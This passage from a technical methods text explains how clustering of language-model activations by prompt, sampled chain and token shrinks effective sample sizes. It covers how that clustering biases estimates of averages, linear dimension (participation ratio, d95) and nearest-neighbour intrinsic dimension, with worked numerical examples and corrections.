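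The lag-one autocorrelation alone does not determine the effective sample size. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that hierarchical structures like those in language typically produce correlations that decay as a power of the distance, much more slowly than geometric decay. If *r*ₖ = 1/√(1 + 0.235*k*), the lag-one autocorrelation is again 0.9, but 300 tokens have an effective sample size of only about 3.7. Doubling the chain to 600 tokens would raise this to about 5.0, whereas with geometric decay it would raise the effective sample size from 16 to 32.

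### Estimating the sum of autocorrelations

Estimating the autocorrelation at every lag and adding up the results doesn't work if the chain's average is subtracted from each state first. The deviations from an average add up to zero, so with the standard estimator the 299 autocorrelations add up to exactly −½, whatever the data. The denominator of the formula is then zero and the effective number of tokens is infinite.

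A better method averages the estimates over many chains at each lag, which reduces the noise, and stops adding at the first lag where the average reaches zero. Some bias remains because subtracting a chain's own average lowers every estimate slightly. With *r*ₖ = 0.9ᵏ and 300 tokens, the averaged estimates cross zero after 26 lags and give an effective number of about 19 instead of the true value of 16.

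Not subtracting the chain averages avoids this bias. The autocorrelation then levels off at long lags, because all tokens in a chain share the effects of that chain and its prompt. The height of the plateau estimates the share of variance between chains, including that between prompts. The area between the curve and the plateau gives the sum for the tokens. The chains must be long enough to show the plateau.

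Cagnetta and Acevedo found such a plateau in real activations. For 500 text samples from the Pile, a large English corpus, they correlated the state at each sample's last token with the states before it. In the shallowest layers, the autocorrelation decayed within a few tokens. In the deepest layers, it had a flat tail across the whole context, so the sum of the autocorrelation, which they call the integrated autocorrelation, grew with depth.

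Two further checks showed that the tail came from differences between the samples' average states. Subtracting each sample's average state removed the tail. Shuffling the tokens within each sample removed everything except a constant autocorrelation at every lag, which matched the share of variance between samples to within 0.01.

Leaving the plateau in the token formula counts the same variance twice, once as autocorrelation and again as differences between chains. Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted the sample averages and found that the integrated autocorrelation rose through the first half of the network, then roughly levelled off. The effective number of tokens therefore depends on the layer, and a value from an early layer would be too high for a deep one.

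### Slow drift

The token formula assumes that the average state, the variance and the autocorrelation are the same at every position, but chains may drift. If they all drift in the same way, for example because states become longer vectors as the answer proceeds, the drift recurs in every repetition of the study and adds no uncertainty to the average. It still inflates the autocorrelation, because tokens near the start lie on one side of the average and tokens near the end on the other. Subtracting the average over chains at each position removes this shared drift, and Cagnetta and Acevedo apply this correction throughout.

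Drift that differs from chain to chain is harder to handle. One chain may move gradually from algebra to checking arithmetic, while another moves to a second method. The correlation then lasts for the whole chain, so the sum keeps growing as the analyst includes more lags. Subtracting the chain's average hides part of the drift and makes the estimate too optimistic. It is safest to treat each chain's average as one observation and not to claim any effective number of tokens.

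Activations seem to violate the assumption. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the autocorrelation of two pretrained models' activations at different positions in samples from the Pile. It varied noticeably with position, but almost not at all in an artificial signal built to have constant statistics. They also found that the 500 preceding states could account for up to 80% of a state's variance.

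These autocorrelations come from existing text, with no repeated answers to the same prompt, so they can't be used to estimate ρ for a study of sampled chains. A researcher planning such a study will probably need a pilot with several chains per prompt, using the same model and layer the study will use.

### All three levels together

With tokens inside chains and chains inside prompts, each level contributes its own variance, divided by the number of independent draws at that level. Let σ²ₚ, σ²𝒸 and σ²ₜ be the variances between prompts, between chains from the same prompt, and between tokens in the same chain, and let *D* be 1 + 2 × the sum of the token autocorrelations. The variance of the overall average is

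σ²ₚ/*K* + σ²𝒸/(*KM*) + σ²ₜ*D*/(*KMT*).

The running example now gets a new set of made-up variances, this time for individual states: 0.3 between prompts, 0.2 between chains and 0.5 between tokens, with *r*ₖ = 0.9ᵏ. The three terms are

- prompts: 0.3/50 = 0.006
- chains: 0.2/10,000 = 0.00002
- tokens: 0.5 × 19/3,000,000 = 0.000003.

They add up to 0.006023. The total variance of a state is 1, so the effective sample size is 1/0.006023, or about 166. The standard error is 0.078, about 134 times what it would be if all 3 million states were independent.

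The prompt term makes up 99.6% of the variance. Keeping only one randomly chosen token from each chain would leave 10,000 states and an effective sample size of 165, so the other 2,990,000 states raise it by about 1. Adding prompts would raise it more, although the best way to divide a budget between prompts and chains also depends on the resources each one requires.

The effective sample size of 166 is a number of independent states. If the analyst first averages each chain, the effective sample size is a number of independent chain averages, which is smaller. Averaging removes most of the variance between tokens, so a chain average has a variance of 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 × 19/300 = 0.532, of which 0.3 is between prompts. This raises ρ from 0.3 to 0.56, and the 10,000 chain averages are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The standard error is still 0.078 because a chain average varies less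 than a single state. A reported effective sample size or ρ is therefore hard to use unless the researcher says whether it refers to states or chain averages.

If a claim covers only these 50 prompts, the prompt term drops out and the standard error is √0.000023, or 0.005. The 3 million states then give the same precision as about 30,000 independent draws from the same prompts (0.7/0.0000232, since 0.7 of the variance is within prompts).

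*From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) illustrates how much this can matter with real activations. The study compared activations across three types of hallucination, with 15 prompts for each type, and repeated the comparison 20 times. When tokens were the observations, two measures based on angles differed strongly between the types in most repetitions. When prompts were the observations, neither measure reached significance in more than one repetition, which is about what a 5% threshold would produce by chance. The lengths of the vectors reached significance in three. With only 15 prompts per type, the test had little power, so real differences may still exist, but the token-level results are not good evidence for them.

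### Statistics other than averages

All these formulas are for averages, and another statistic computed from the same data can have a very different effective sample size. The three-level formula applies to an average turning angle, but the variances and autocorrelations have to be computed from the angles, not the states.

Clustering can make the estimate of a difference between two conditions more precise. Suppose an instruction changes the score by the same amount on every prompt, and each prompt appears equally often with and without it. The prompts' own effects on the score then cancel in the difference, and its design effect is 1 − ρ. With Keough's ρ of 0.171, this is 0.83, compared with 5.15 for the overall average. If the instruction changes the score more on some prompts than on others, the design effect is larger and can be well above 1.

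Keough's comparison of three Gemini generations, all tested on the same 350 prompts, fits this pattern. A test that treated every answer as independent gave a statistic of 293.57. Dividing it by the design effect for an average would reduce it to 57. A paired test with prompts as the observations gave 243.49, with a p-value around 10⁻⁵³. The two tests rank the data differently, so their statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the correction for an average would clearly have been too severe here.

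The effective sample size is different again for estimates of spread. With one value per chain, the running example has 50 × 199 = 9,950 degrees of freedom for the variance within prompts but only 49 for the variance between them. Linear dimension depends on the covariances of the activations, for which the design effect contains ρ² instead of ρ.

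## Counting linear dimensions from clustered samples

A small sample makes activations look lower-dimensional than they are. Researchers usually claim that activations have few dimensions, so this error favours their claim. Clustering makes the error worse, because a study with thousands of chains can still sample few prompts.

### Two summaries of the eigenvalues

If λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, the two measures of linear dimension have these formulas:

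- d95 is the smallest *m* for which λ₁ + … + λₘ ≥ 0.95 × Σλᵢ.
- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

If 100 directions have equal variance and the rest have none, d95 is 95 and the participation ratio is 100. With unequal eigenvalues, d95 is usually larger. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) note in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that a number of principal components equal to the participation ratio typically covers 70–80% of the variance. When the eigenvalues decay slowly and geometrically, d95 is about 1.5 times the participation ratio.

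The analyst has to subtract the average state before counting dimensions, because otherwise a large offset shared by all states counts as a direction of its own. Suppose 100 directions have equal variance and the average state lies along another direction, with a squared length equal to the total variance. Without centring, the participation ratio is 2² / (1 + 1/100), or about 4, instead of 100.

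### The rank ceiling

The 50 prompt averages in the running example vary along at most 49 directions, no matter how many chains the analyst samples, because their deviations from the overall average add up to zero. The participation ratio of the averages therefore can't exceed 49. Their d95 can't exceed 47, because the 47 largest of 49 eigenvalues always account for at least 47/49, or about 96%, of the variance.

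Pooling all 10,000 chains allows more directions because the chains also vary around their prompt averages. If the state vector is long enough, that variation can span up to 50 × 199 = 9,950 further directions, but these only describe how chains from the same prompt differ.

The ceiling can still limit d95 for the pooled data. If the prompt averages account for at least 95% of the sample variance, the 49 directions between them reach the threshold, so d95 is at most 49 regardless of the number of chains. This condition always holds at the last prompt token.

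### Bias with independent states

Estimates can be far too low even when they are well below the ceiling. Suppose an analyst records *N* independent states from a distribution with a known mean of zero, total variance *S* and true participation ratio *P*. The numerator of the estimate is the average squared length of the states, squared, which is close to *S*². The denominator is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average squared dot product over all *N*² ordered pairs of states, including each state paired with itself.

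For two different states, the expected squared dot product is the true sum of squared eigenvalues, *S*²/*P*. For a state paired with itself, it is the fourth power of the state's length. In high dimensions most states have nearly the same length, so this is about *S*². These self-pairs make up 1/*N* of all pairs, and the average is therefore about *S*²/*P* + *S*²/*N*. Dividing *S*² by it gives

1/estimate ≈ 1/*P* + 1/*N*.

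A true value of 100 reads as 50 with 100 independent states and as 99 with 10,000.

Chun and colleagues derive the same relation with an extra term, one divided by the number of neurons, for experiments that record only some of the neurons in a brain region. Researchers who record a whole layer can leave that term out. When some states are much longer than others, researchers have to multiply *N* by the square of the states' mean squared length, divided by the mean fourth power of their lengths. If one state in a hundred is ten times as long as the rest, that factor is 1.99²/100.99 = 0.039, and 10,000 independent states are equivalent to only about 390 of equal length.

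Repeating the study wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, derived the same formula for weather maps, and one for the scatter of the estimate. In their example, with a true value of 20 and a sample of 100 independent maps, the estimates average 16.7 with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so they agree closely but are nearly all too low. The formulas also fitted samples from 48 winters of atmospheric pressure data.

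Chun and colleagues found this bias in the language model Llama 3. They recorded its state at the last token of up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much lower than their corrected one, but it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The pattern survived because, under the formula, a higher true value always gives a higher estimate when *N* is the same at every layer, although the differences shrink. With 48 sentences, true values of 50 and 200 would give estimates of about 24 and 39.

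Comparisons between groups of different sizes are riskier. Suppose a study has correct answers from 200 prompts and incorrect answers from 50, with one chain per prompt. If both groups have a true participation ratio of 100, the estimate is 67 for the correct answers and 33 for the incorrect ones.

d95 has no equally simple formula, but its error tends to go in the same direction. Principal component analysis fits its directions to the sample, so they capture chance variation as well as real structure. On average, the first *m* components hold at least as much variance in the sample as the best *m* directions hold in the population, so the analyst tends to reach 95% with too few components.

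### Bias with clustered states

Suppose the analyst takes one state per chain, for example at token 150, from *M* chains for each of *K* prompts. As in the model for averages, each state is the sum of a shared prompt part, which accounts for a fraction ρ of the total variance, and an independent chain part. There are now three kinds of pairs.

| Pair | Share of all pairs | Expected squared dot product |
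|---|---|---|
| The same state twice | 1/(*KM*) | *S*² |
| Same prompt, different chains | (*M* − 1)/(*KM*) | ρ²*S*² + *S*²/*P* |
| Different prompts | 1 − 1/*K* | *S*²/*P* |

Two chains from the same prompt share their prompt part, so their dot product includes that part's squared length, which is about ρ*S*. Squaring the dot product turns this term into ρ²*S*². The rest of the dot product behaves roughly like the dot product of two states from different prompts.

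Weighting each value by its share of the pairs gives *S*²/*P* + *S*² × [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ²]/(*KM*), apart from small terms. This has the same form as the result for independent states, with *N* replaced by

effective *N* = *KM* / [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ²].

However many chains the analyst samples, it can't exceed *K*/ρ². The design effect for an average has ρ where this one has ρ², so the same chains are worth more for estimating the participation ratio than for estimating an average.

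If ρ is 0.5 in the running example, the denominator is 1 + 199 × 0.25 = 50.75, and the effective *N* is 10,000/50.75, or 197. If the true participation ratio is 100, the expected estimate is then 1/(1/100 + 1/197), or about 66. An analyst who used the raw count of 10,000 chains would expect an estimate of 99 and conclude that the bias was negligible.

| ρ | Effective *N* | Ceiling, *K*/ρ² | True 20 reads as | True 100 reads as | True 500 reads as |
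|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,344 | 5,000 | 20 | 97 | 435 |
| 0.3 | 529 | 556 | 19 | 84 | 257 |
| 0.5 | 197 | 200 | 18 | 66 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 78 | 78 | 16 | 44 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14 | 33 | 45 |

The bias is small when the true dimension is far below the effective *N*. An estimate of 18 at ρ = 0.5 is good evidence of a low dimension, because the corrected value would be about 20. An estimate of 141 is much harder to interpret, because a modest error in ρ would change the corrected value a lot.

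Spreading the same 10,000 chains over more prompts reduces the bias. With 100 prompts and 100 chains each, the effective *N* at a ρ of 0.5 is 388, and a true value of 100 is estimated as 80. Unequal numbers of chains per prompt increase the bias. As in the formula for averages, Σ*M*ₖ²/*N* replaces *M*, where *M*ₖ is the number of chains from prompt *k* and *N* is the total number of chains. If half the prompts have 40 chains and the other half have 360, instead of 200 each, the effective *N* falls from 197 to 121.

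For a claim about these 50 prompts only, the estimate of 66 is close to correct. With unlimited chains from the same prompts, the estimated participation ratio would converge to 1/(1/100 + 0.25/50), or about 67, which is the true value for states from these prompts. The estimate is too low when the researcher presents it as a property of the model's answers to prompts of this kind.

The formula treats the average state as known, although analysts have to estimate it. This makes little difference with 50 prompts (at a ρ of 1, the effective *N* is 49 instead of 50). The formula also assumes that states are roughly normally distributed and that both the states and their prompt parts have many dimensions, so that their lengths are nearly constant. If a few prompts have unusually long prompt parts, the effective *N* is lower. When the prompt parts have a participation ratio of 50, including the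 largest term missing from the second row of the table of pairs would change the reading only from 66.3 to 65.9, but the formula is only a rough guide when there are few dimensions.

### Squared correlations between tokens

Bretherton and colleagues explain the difference between ρ and ρ² in more general terms. The effective sample size for an average depends on the correlations between observations, while for variances and covariances it depends on the squares of those correlations. If the autocorrelation of a series of *T* values falls geometrically from *r* at lag one, the effective sample size for variances and covariances is *T*(1 − *r*²)/(1 + *r*²). With an *r* of 0.9, 300 tokens have an effective sample size of 31 for variances and covariances and 16 for an average.

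The same principle applies to all 3 million states. The effective *N* for the participation ratio is one divided by the average squared correlation over all pairs of states. A pair's correlation is the expected dot product of its two states divided by *S*. The three-level example in the previous section had variance shares of 0.3 for prompts, 0.2 for chains and 0.5 for tokens, with a token autocorrelation of 0.9ᵏ at lag *k*.

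- Two states from different chains of one prompt have a correlation of 0.3, which is 0.09 when squared.
- Two states *k* tokens apart in one chain have a correlation of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵏ. Its square averages 0.288 over all pairs in a chain of 300 tokens.
- States from different prompts have a correlation of zero.

The average over all pairs is (0.288/200 + 0.09 × 199/200)/50 = 0.00182, so the effective *N* is about 550. Using one state per chain would give 529, so the other 2,990,000 states add 21.

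### Using only pairs from different prompts

One remedy is to use only pairs from different prompts, since these have the right expected value (third row of the table of pairs).

Chun and colleagues correct the bias for independent samples by averaging only over products of different states. Because the average state is unknown, some of their terms multiply four different states. Their estimates of the numerator and denominator are each unbiased, and dividing one by the other adds only a small bias. In simulated data with a true value of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

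Their estimator assumes that the rows of the data are independent, so applying it directly to the pooled chains would barely help. It would remove the 10,000 pairs that use the same state twice but keep the 1,990,000 pairs of different chains from the same prompt. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the estimate would rise from 66.3 to 66.8, while the true value is 100.

The states in each product therefore have to come from different prompts. One way to do this with existing code is to

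1. pick one chain at random from each prompt
2. compute the numerator and denominator of the corrected estimator from those 50 states
3. repeat this many times with new picks
4. average the numerators and the denominators separately, then divide.

This method doesn't require a value of ρ. The alternative, solving the bias formula for *P*, depends on an accurate estimate of ρ. For example, a measured value of 66.3 corrects to 100 if ρ is 0.5, but to 91 if ρ is 0.45 and to 112 if it is 0.55.

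Fifty prompts, which form 1,225 pairs, are enough for a useful estimate in favourable cases. If 100 directions have equal variance, each squared dot product has a standard deviation of about √2 times its average, so one chain per prompt gives a relative standard error of about √(2/1,225), or 4%. Unequal variances make the estimate noisier.

If the prompts are a random sample from a fixed benchmark and the claim is about that benchmark, the quantity to estimate is different. Chun and colleagues give a version of the estimator for this case, which requires the size of the full benchmark. It also assumes one row per sampled item, so a study with many chains per prompt would again have to avoid combining chains from the same prompt in products that require different items.

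These methods work for the participation ratio because it depends only on sums over pairs. They have no equivalent for d95, which depends on the individual eigenvalues. The participation ratio is therefore safer to report when there are few prompts.

### Separate dimensions between and within prompts

A pooled dimension can be misleading even when the sample is large enough. Suppose the prompt parts have a participation ratio of 10, the chain parts have one of 200, each accounts for half the variance, and they lie in perpendicular directions. The pooled participation ratio is 1/(0.25/10 + 0.25/200), or about 38, which describes neither the differences between problems (10) nor the differences between answers to one problem (200).

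The remedy is to split the covariance matrix into within-prompt and between-prompt parts. *Eigenvalue distributions of variance components estimators in high-dimensional random effects models* (Fan and Johnstone, 2016) studies this split for genetics, where researchers measure many traits in families of half-siblings or twins. With *B* and *W* now the matrix versions of the mean squares used to estimate ρ, *W* estimates the within-prompt covariance and (*B* − *W*)/*M* estimates the between-prompt covariance.

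Subtracting *W* matters most when there are few chains per prompt, because averaging over fewer chains leaves more chain variation in the prompt averages. At a ρ of 0.5, this leftover variation makes up 17% of the variance of the averages with five chains per prompt, but only about 0.5% with 200.

The within-prompt covariance has 9,950 degrees of freedom, so a true participation ratio of 200 would be estimated at about 196. The between-prompt covariance has only 49 degrees of freedom, so a true value of 100 would be estimated at about 33. A study with many chains and few prompts therefore measures variation among answers to one problem much better than differences between problems.

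The figure of 196 depends on the assumption that chains vary in the same directions for every prompt. If the chains from each prompt vary along 10 directions of their own, 50 prompts can reveal at most 500 within-prompt directions. Sampling more chains per prompt would not reveal the directions specific to prompts outside the sample.

Another problem with the between-prompt estimate is that it can have negative eigenvalues. A covariance matrix cannot, and d95 makes little sense for a matrix that does. *B* has at most 49 nonzero eigenvalues, whereas *W* can have one for every entry of the state vector. In a layer with 4,096 entries, subtracting a full-rank *W* therefore leaves at least 4,047 negative eigenvalues.

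Fan and Johnstone show how to predict the distribution of estimated eigenvalues from the two true covariance matrices. Their results work well for studies with many groups of limited size, such as 2,000 prompts with five chains each, but poorly for 50 prompts with 200 chains each.

Products across prompts can avoid the subtraction. Suppose we have two chains from one prompt, with centred states *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two from another, with centred states *y*₁ and *y*₂. Over many such sets, the average of (*x*₁·*y*₁)(*x*₂·*y*₂) estimates the sum of the squared between-prompt eigenvalues, and the average of (*x*₁·*x*₂)(*y*₁·*y*₂) estimates the square of the eigenvalues' sum. Each chain appears only once in each product, so its chain-specific part averages out. Dividing the second average by the first gives the between-prompt participation ratio.

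Chun and colleagues similarly remove measurement noise by multiplying values from two recordings of the same inputs. They warn that noise common to both recordings, such as slow drift, doesn't cancel fully. Separately sampled chains are independent given the prompt, so they meet the independence requirement.

### Why drifting chains look low-dimensional

Many analyses pool tokens from a single chain. If the chain drifts, its linear dimension can look very low even though it keeps moving in new directions.

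The simplest model of drift is a random walk, in which each state equals the previous state plus a random step with mean zero. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the walk's principal components. When the steps can go in many more directions than the walk has steps, any two steps are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of two states depends only on their positions in the walk. For a long walk of *n* steps, the *k*th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/[1 − cos(π*k*/*n*)], which falls as 1/*k*².

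Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, the *k*th component holds a share of 6/(π²*k*²) of the variance. The first three hold 61%, 15% and 7%, and 12 components are enough for 95%. The sum of 1/*k*⁴ is π⁴/90, so the participation ratio is

(π²/6)² / (π⁴/90) = 90/36 = 2.5.

A random walk of 300 tokens can span 299 directions, but its d95 is about 12 and its participation ratio is about 2.5. Making the walk longer hardly changes either number.

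The random walk also looks smooth when plotted on its principal components. At step *t* of *n*, its position along the *k*th component follows cos(π*kt*/*n*). Along the first component it moves steadily from one end to the other, and along the second it goes out and comes back. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A researcher could easily mistake this arc for a curved surface that guides the model's reasoning, though the steps are random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and found that its projections closely matched the predicted curves.

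Researchers had noticed that the first two principal components held most of the variance in the path a network's weights take during training. The eigenvalues for ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, resembled those of a random walk with drift, so this concentration of variance is weak evidence that training follows a simple path.

Neuroscientists face similar problems with recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn that the intuitive reading of a principal component analysis can be wrong because the method optimises particular statistical features of the data. Their paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, is a commentary on a study by Shinn.

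The result is fairly robust to the type of walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that momentum, where each step partly repeats the last, leaves the eigenvalue shares of a very long walk unchanged. A constant drift in one direction dominates the first component, and the remaining components behave like those of a walk without drift.

A pull back towards a central point raises the effective *N*, because the chain eventually stops spreading out and its later states become nearly independent of the early ones. With a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, for example, 300 tokens have an effective *N* of 31, which is far more than the 2.5 without the pull but still a low limit on the dimension of one chain.

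Pooling several chains helps if they drift in different directions. Suppose all chains from a prompt start at the same state and then follow independent random walks. If two states in the same chain are at positions *u* and *v*, as fractions of the chain's length, their expected dot product, measured from the shared start, is proportional to the smaller of *u* and *v*. With the constant of proportionality set to 1, the average squared length is ½ and the average squared dot product within a chain is 1/6, so each chain adds (½)²/(1/6) = 1.5 to the participation ratio. The 60,000 states from 200 chains would have a participation ratio of about 300. If the chains drift together, the ratio would be lower.

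One simple check is to take one state per chain at the same token position, which removes drift along the chain from the sample and leaves only the clustering by prompt. Another is to compute the participation ratio of the steps, meaning the differences between successive states. This ratio would be close to 299 for a 300-token random walk in a space of very high dimension, but it can't exceed 5 for a chain confined to a flat five-dimensional subspace.

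But the second check can miss a real low-dimensional path. If a chain moves slowly along a simple curve while making small random jumps in many directions, the jumps can dominate the steps even though the curve accounts for most of the variance of the states.

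## Nearest-neighbour dimension estimates when neighbours share a prompt

Estimates of local intrinsic dimension are usually computed from the distances between each state and its nearest neighbours, and clustering can change which states those neighbours are. The estimate may then be very precise but describe how answers to one prompt differ, or how states change from token to token within one answer, even though the researcher meant to describe the model's states in general.

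### Two estimators

A ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions has a volume proportional to *r*ᵈ, so the spacing of evenly spread neighbours depends on *d*.

The estimator TwoNN, from Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, needs only two distances per state: *r*₁ to the nearest neighbour and *r*₂ to the second nearest. Let μ be the ratio *r*₂/*r*₁. Once we know *r*₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂. The chance that it lies within *r*₂/*x* of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, (1/*x*)ᵈ, so

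P(μ > *x*) = *x*⁻ᵈ.

The density of the states has dropped out. It can differ from one region to another, as long as it is roughly constant around each state out to the second neighbour. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line with slope *d*, which gives the procedure:

1. find *r*₁ and *r*₂ for every state and compute μ
2. sort the ratios and let *F* be the share of states with a ratio no larger than the current one
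3. discard the largest 10% of the ratios
4. plot −ln(1 − *F*) against ln μ and fit a line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate.

The third step matters when a few states have very distant second neighbours. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated the dimension as 6.05 using all the ratios and 22.16 after discarding the largest tenth.

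There is also a version without a line. The formula implies that ln μ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/*d*, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is *N*/Σ ln μ, or one divided by the average log ratio. Here it is for four states with made-up distances:

| State | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | μ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.693 |
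| D | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.095 |

The logarithms add up to 1.376, and 4/1.376 is 2.9. State D lies in a much sparser region than the others, but the estimate uses only its ratio. The line fit excludes state C, where *F* is 1 and −ln(1 − *F*) is infinite, and gives a slope of 3.5. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) also writes the estimate as an average of −ln(1 − *F*)/ln μ over the states, which is 3.4 for the remaining three. These versions agree closely in large samples, but researchers should report which one they used.

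The older estimator of Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses the *k* nearest neighbours. If *T*ⱼ is the distance to the *j*th nearest, the estimate at one state is

(*k* − 1) / Σ ln(*T*ₖ/*T*ⱼ), summed over *j* from 1 to *k* − 1.

A state has its four nearest neighbours at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. The logs of the ratios of the largest distance to the other three are 0.693, 0.511 and 0.288, which add up to 1.492. With *k* = 4, the estimate is 3/1.492 = 2.0. Replacing *k* − 1 with *k* − 2 in the numerator removes a bias that is large at small *k* and negligible at large *k*. In this example, it lowers the estimate to 1.3.

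Levina and Bickel average the estimates over all states, and then over values of *k* from 10 to 20. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, instead take the harmonic mean over states, that is, they average the log ratios before inverting. With *k* = 2, the harmonic mean is the same as the maximum-likelihood version of TwoNN.

TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator both assume that states are independent and that their density is locally even. Levina–Bickel needs even density out to the *k*th neighbour, which is a stronger requirement than TwoNN's. Chains from the same prompt violate both assumptions because they are correlated and bunch together.

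### Neighbours from the same prompt

Suppose the analyst in the running example takes the state at token 150 of every chain. Chains from one prompt vary along 3 coordinates, and prompts differ along 10 further coordinates, so describing the state for a new prompt takes 13 numbers.

Each state matches the 199 others from its prompt exactly on the 10 prompt coordinates and differs from states from other prompts on all 10. If its nearest neighbours come from its own prompt, both estimators return about 3, and sampling more chains only brings those neighbours closer. Assuming independence, the standard error is *d*/√*N*, as worked out below, so the analyst would report 3 ± 0.06 when the dimension for new prompts is 13.

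The estimate of 3 is correct for claims about these 50 prompts alone, because their states lie on 50 separate three-dimensional patches.

How often the neighbours share a prompt depends on both ρ and the dimension. For a rough calculation, suppose that prompts and chains vary along the same *d* coordinates, with normal distributions, and that prompts account for a fraction ρ of the variance along each. The chains from one prompt then have √(1 − ρ) times the spread of the pooled states along every coordinate, and occupy (1 − ρ)^(*d*/2) times the volume. Chains from the other 49 prompts are spread over the full volume. The share of close neighbours that come from a state's own prompt is therefore about

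1 / [1 + 49 × (1 − ρ)^(*d*/2)].

| ρ | *d* = 10 | *d* = 20 | *d* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 6% | 22% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 42% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 95% | 100% |

In high dimensions, a moderate ρ is enough to make nearly all neighbours come from the same prompt. This does little harm in this model, because the chains from one prompt vary along all *d* coordinates and so have the right dimension. It does harm when prompts also differ along directions in which the chains don't vary, as in the example with 3 and 10 coordinates. Other prompts are then even farther away, and the table understates the share of neighbours from the same prompt.

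### When the number of chains passes *k*

A state has only *M* − 1 possible neighbours from its own prompt. If the estimator uses more neighbours than that, some must come from other prompts.

TwoNN uses only a state's two nearest neighbours, so a few chains per prompt are enough to change which prompts they come from. With one chain per prompt, both neighbours come from other prompts. With three or more, both can come from the state's own prompt. With exactly two, the nearest neighbour is the state's companion from the same prompt, and the second nearest comes from another prompt. If companions lie at distance 1 and states from other prompts at distance 10, every ratio of second to first distance is 10, and the estimated dimension is 1/ln 10 = 0.43. Discarding the largest 10% of the ratios doesn't help because they are all large.

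The Levina–Bickel estimator changes over a wider range. With 10 chains per prompt and *k* = 20, nine of the 19 log ratios come from companions, and each is ln 10 = 2.3. The other ten are close to 0, because states from other prompts are all about equally far away. The estimate is 19/(9 × 2.3), or 0.92. If the other prompts were at distance 2 instead of 10, it would be 19/(9 × 0.69), or 3.0.

Both numbers measure the gap between prompts rather than any surface in the data. Rao and colleagues warn that changes in spacing affect distance-based estimates as if the dimension had changed, and spacing changes abruptly at the edge of a prompt's cluster. They studied networks that turn a latitude and longitude into a vector. For one, SatCLIP-L40, three distance-based estimators gave dimensions between 2.0 and 2.4 at 100,000 locations, while an estimator based on angles gave 8.1.

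Two studies that use the same model, prompts and code can therefore report different dimensions because one sampled 5 chains per prompt and the other 50. Averaging over *k* from 10 to 20 can also combine incompatible estimates. With 15 chains per prompt, a point's nearest neighbours can all be companions when *k* is at most 14, but larger values of *k* must include neighbours from other prompts.

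When states are identical, as they are at the last prompt token, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are both zero and their ratio is undefined, so the analyst has to remove the duplicates first.

### Neighbours from the same chain

Pooling tokens makes the problem worse because the nearest neighbours of a token's state are often the states just before and after it, and the estimate then describes the path the states follow through a prompt.

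On a long, straight path with equal steps, each state away from the ends has neighbours at distances 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. With *k* = 10, the nine log ratios in the Levina–Bickel formula add up to 6.52, so the estimate is 9/6.52, or 1.4. It approaches 1 as *k* grows. TwoNN fails here because *r*₁ equals *r*₂ at each of these states, so each log ratio is 0 and the estimate is infinite. Real steps vary in length, which makes the TwoNN estimate finite, but it then depends on how the steps vary as well as on the path's shape.

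In a random walk through a high-dimensional space, the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, so by Pythagoras' theorem two states *j* tokens apart are separated by about √*j* step lengths. The neighbours therefore lie at distances of about 1, 1, √2, √2, √3, √3 and so on. Taking square roots halves every log ratio, which doubles the dimension estimate to 2.8 at *k* = 10. The estimate approaches 2 as *k* grows.

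Even if the walk could move through a thousand directions, its estimated local dimension would still be near 2, just as its participation ratio was near 2.5 in the previous section. An analyst who pools the 3 million states of the running example and finds a dimension of 2 may have found only that each state lies close to the one before it.

### The Theiler window

Physicists who study chaotic systems have a standard precaution against this, called the *Theiler window*. They often estimate the *correlation dimension*, *d*, by counting pairs of states. The share of pairs closer than ε, written *C*(ε), grows roughly as εᵈ, so the slope of ln *C*(ε) against ln ε estimates *d*. The Theiler window excludes from the count every pair whose positions in time differ by less than some number *w*. Deshmukh, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *Using Curvature to Select the Time Lag for Delay Reconstruction*,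 describe the aim as making the remaining pairs resemble an independent sample.

Hegger, Kantz and Schreiber, in *Practical implementation of nonlinear time series methods*, advise choosing *w* generously. The lag at which the autocorrelation reaches zero may be too short, because autocorrelation measures only linear dependence. A long series loses only a small share of its pairs to the window, since the number of pairs grows with the square of its length. But in a single chain of 300 tokens, a window of 50 removes 13,475 of the 44,850 pairs, or 30%.

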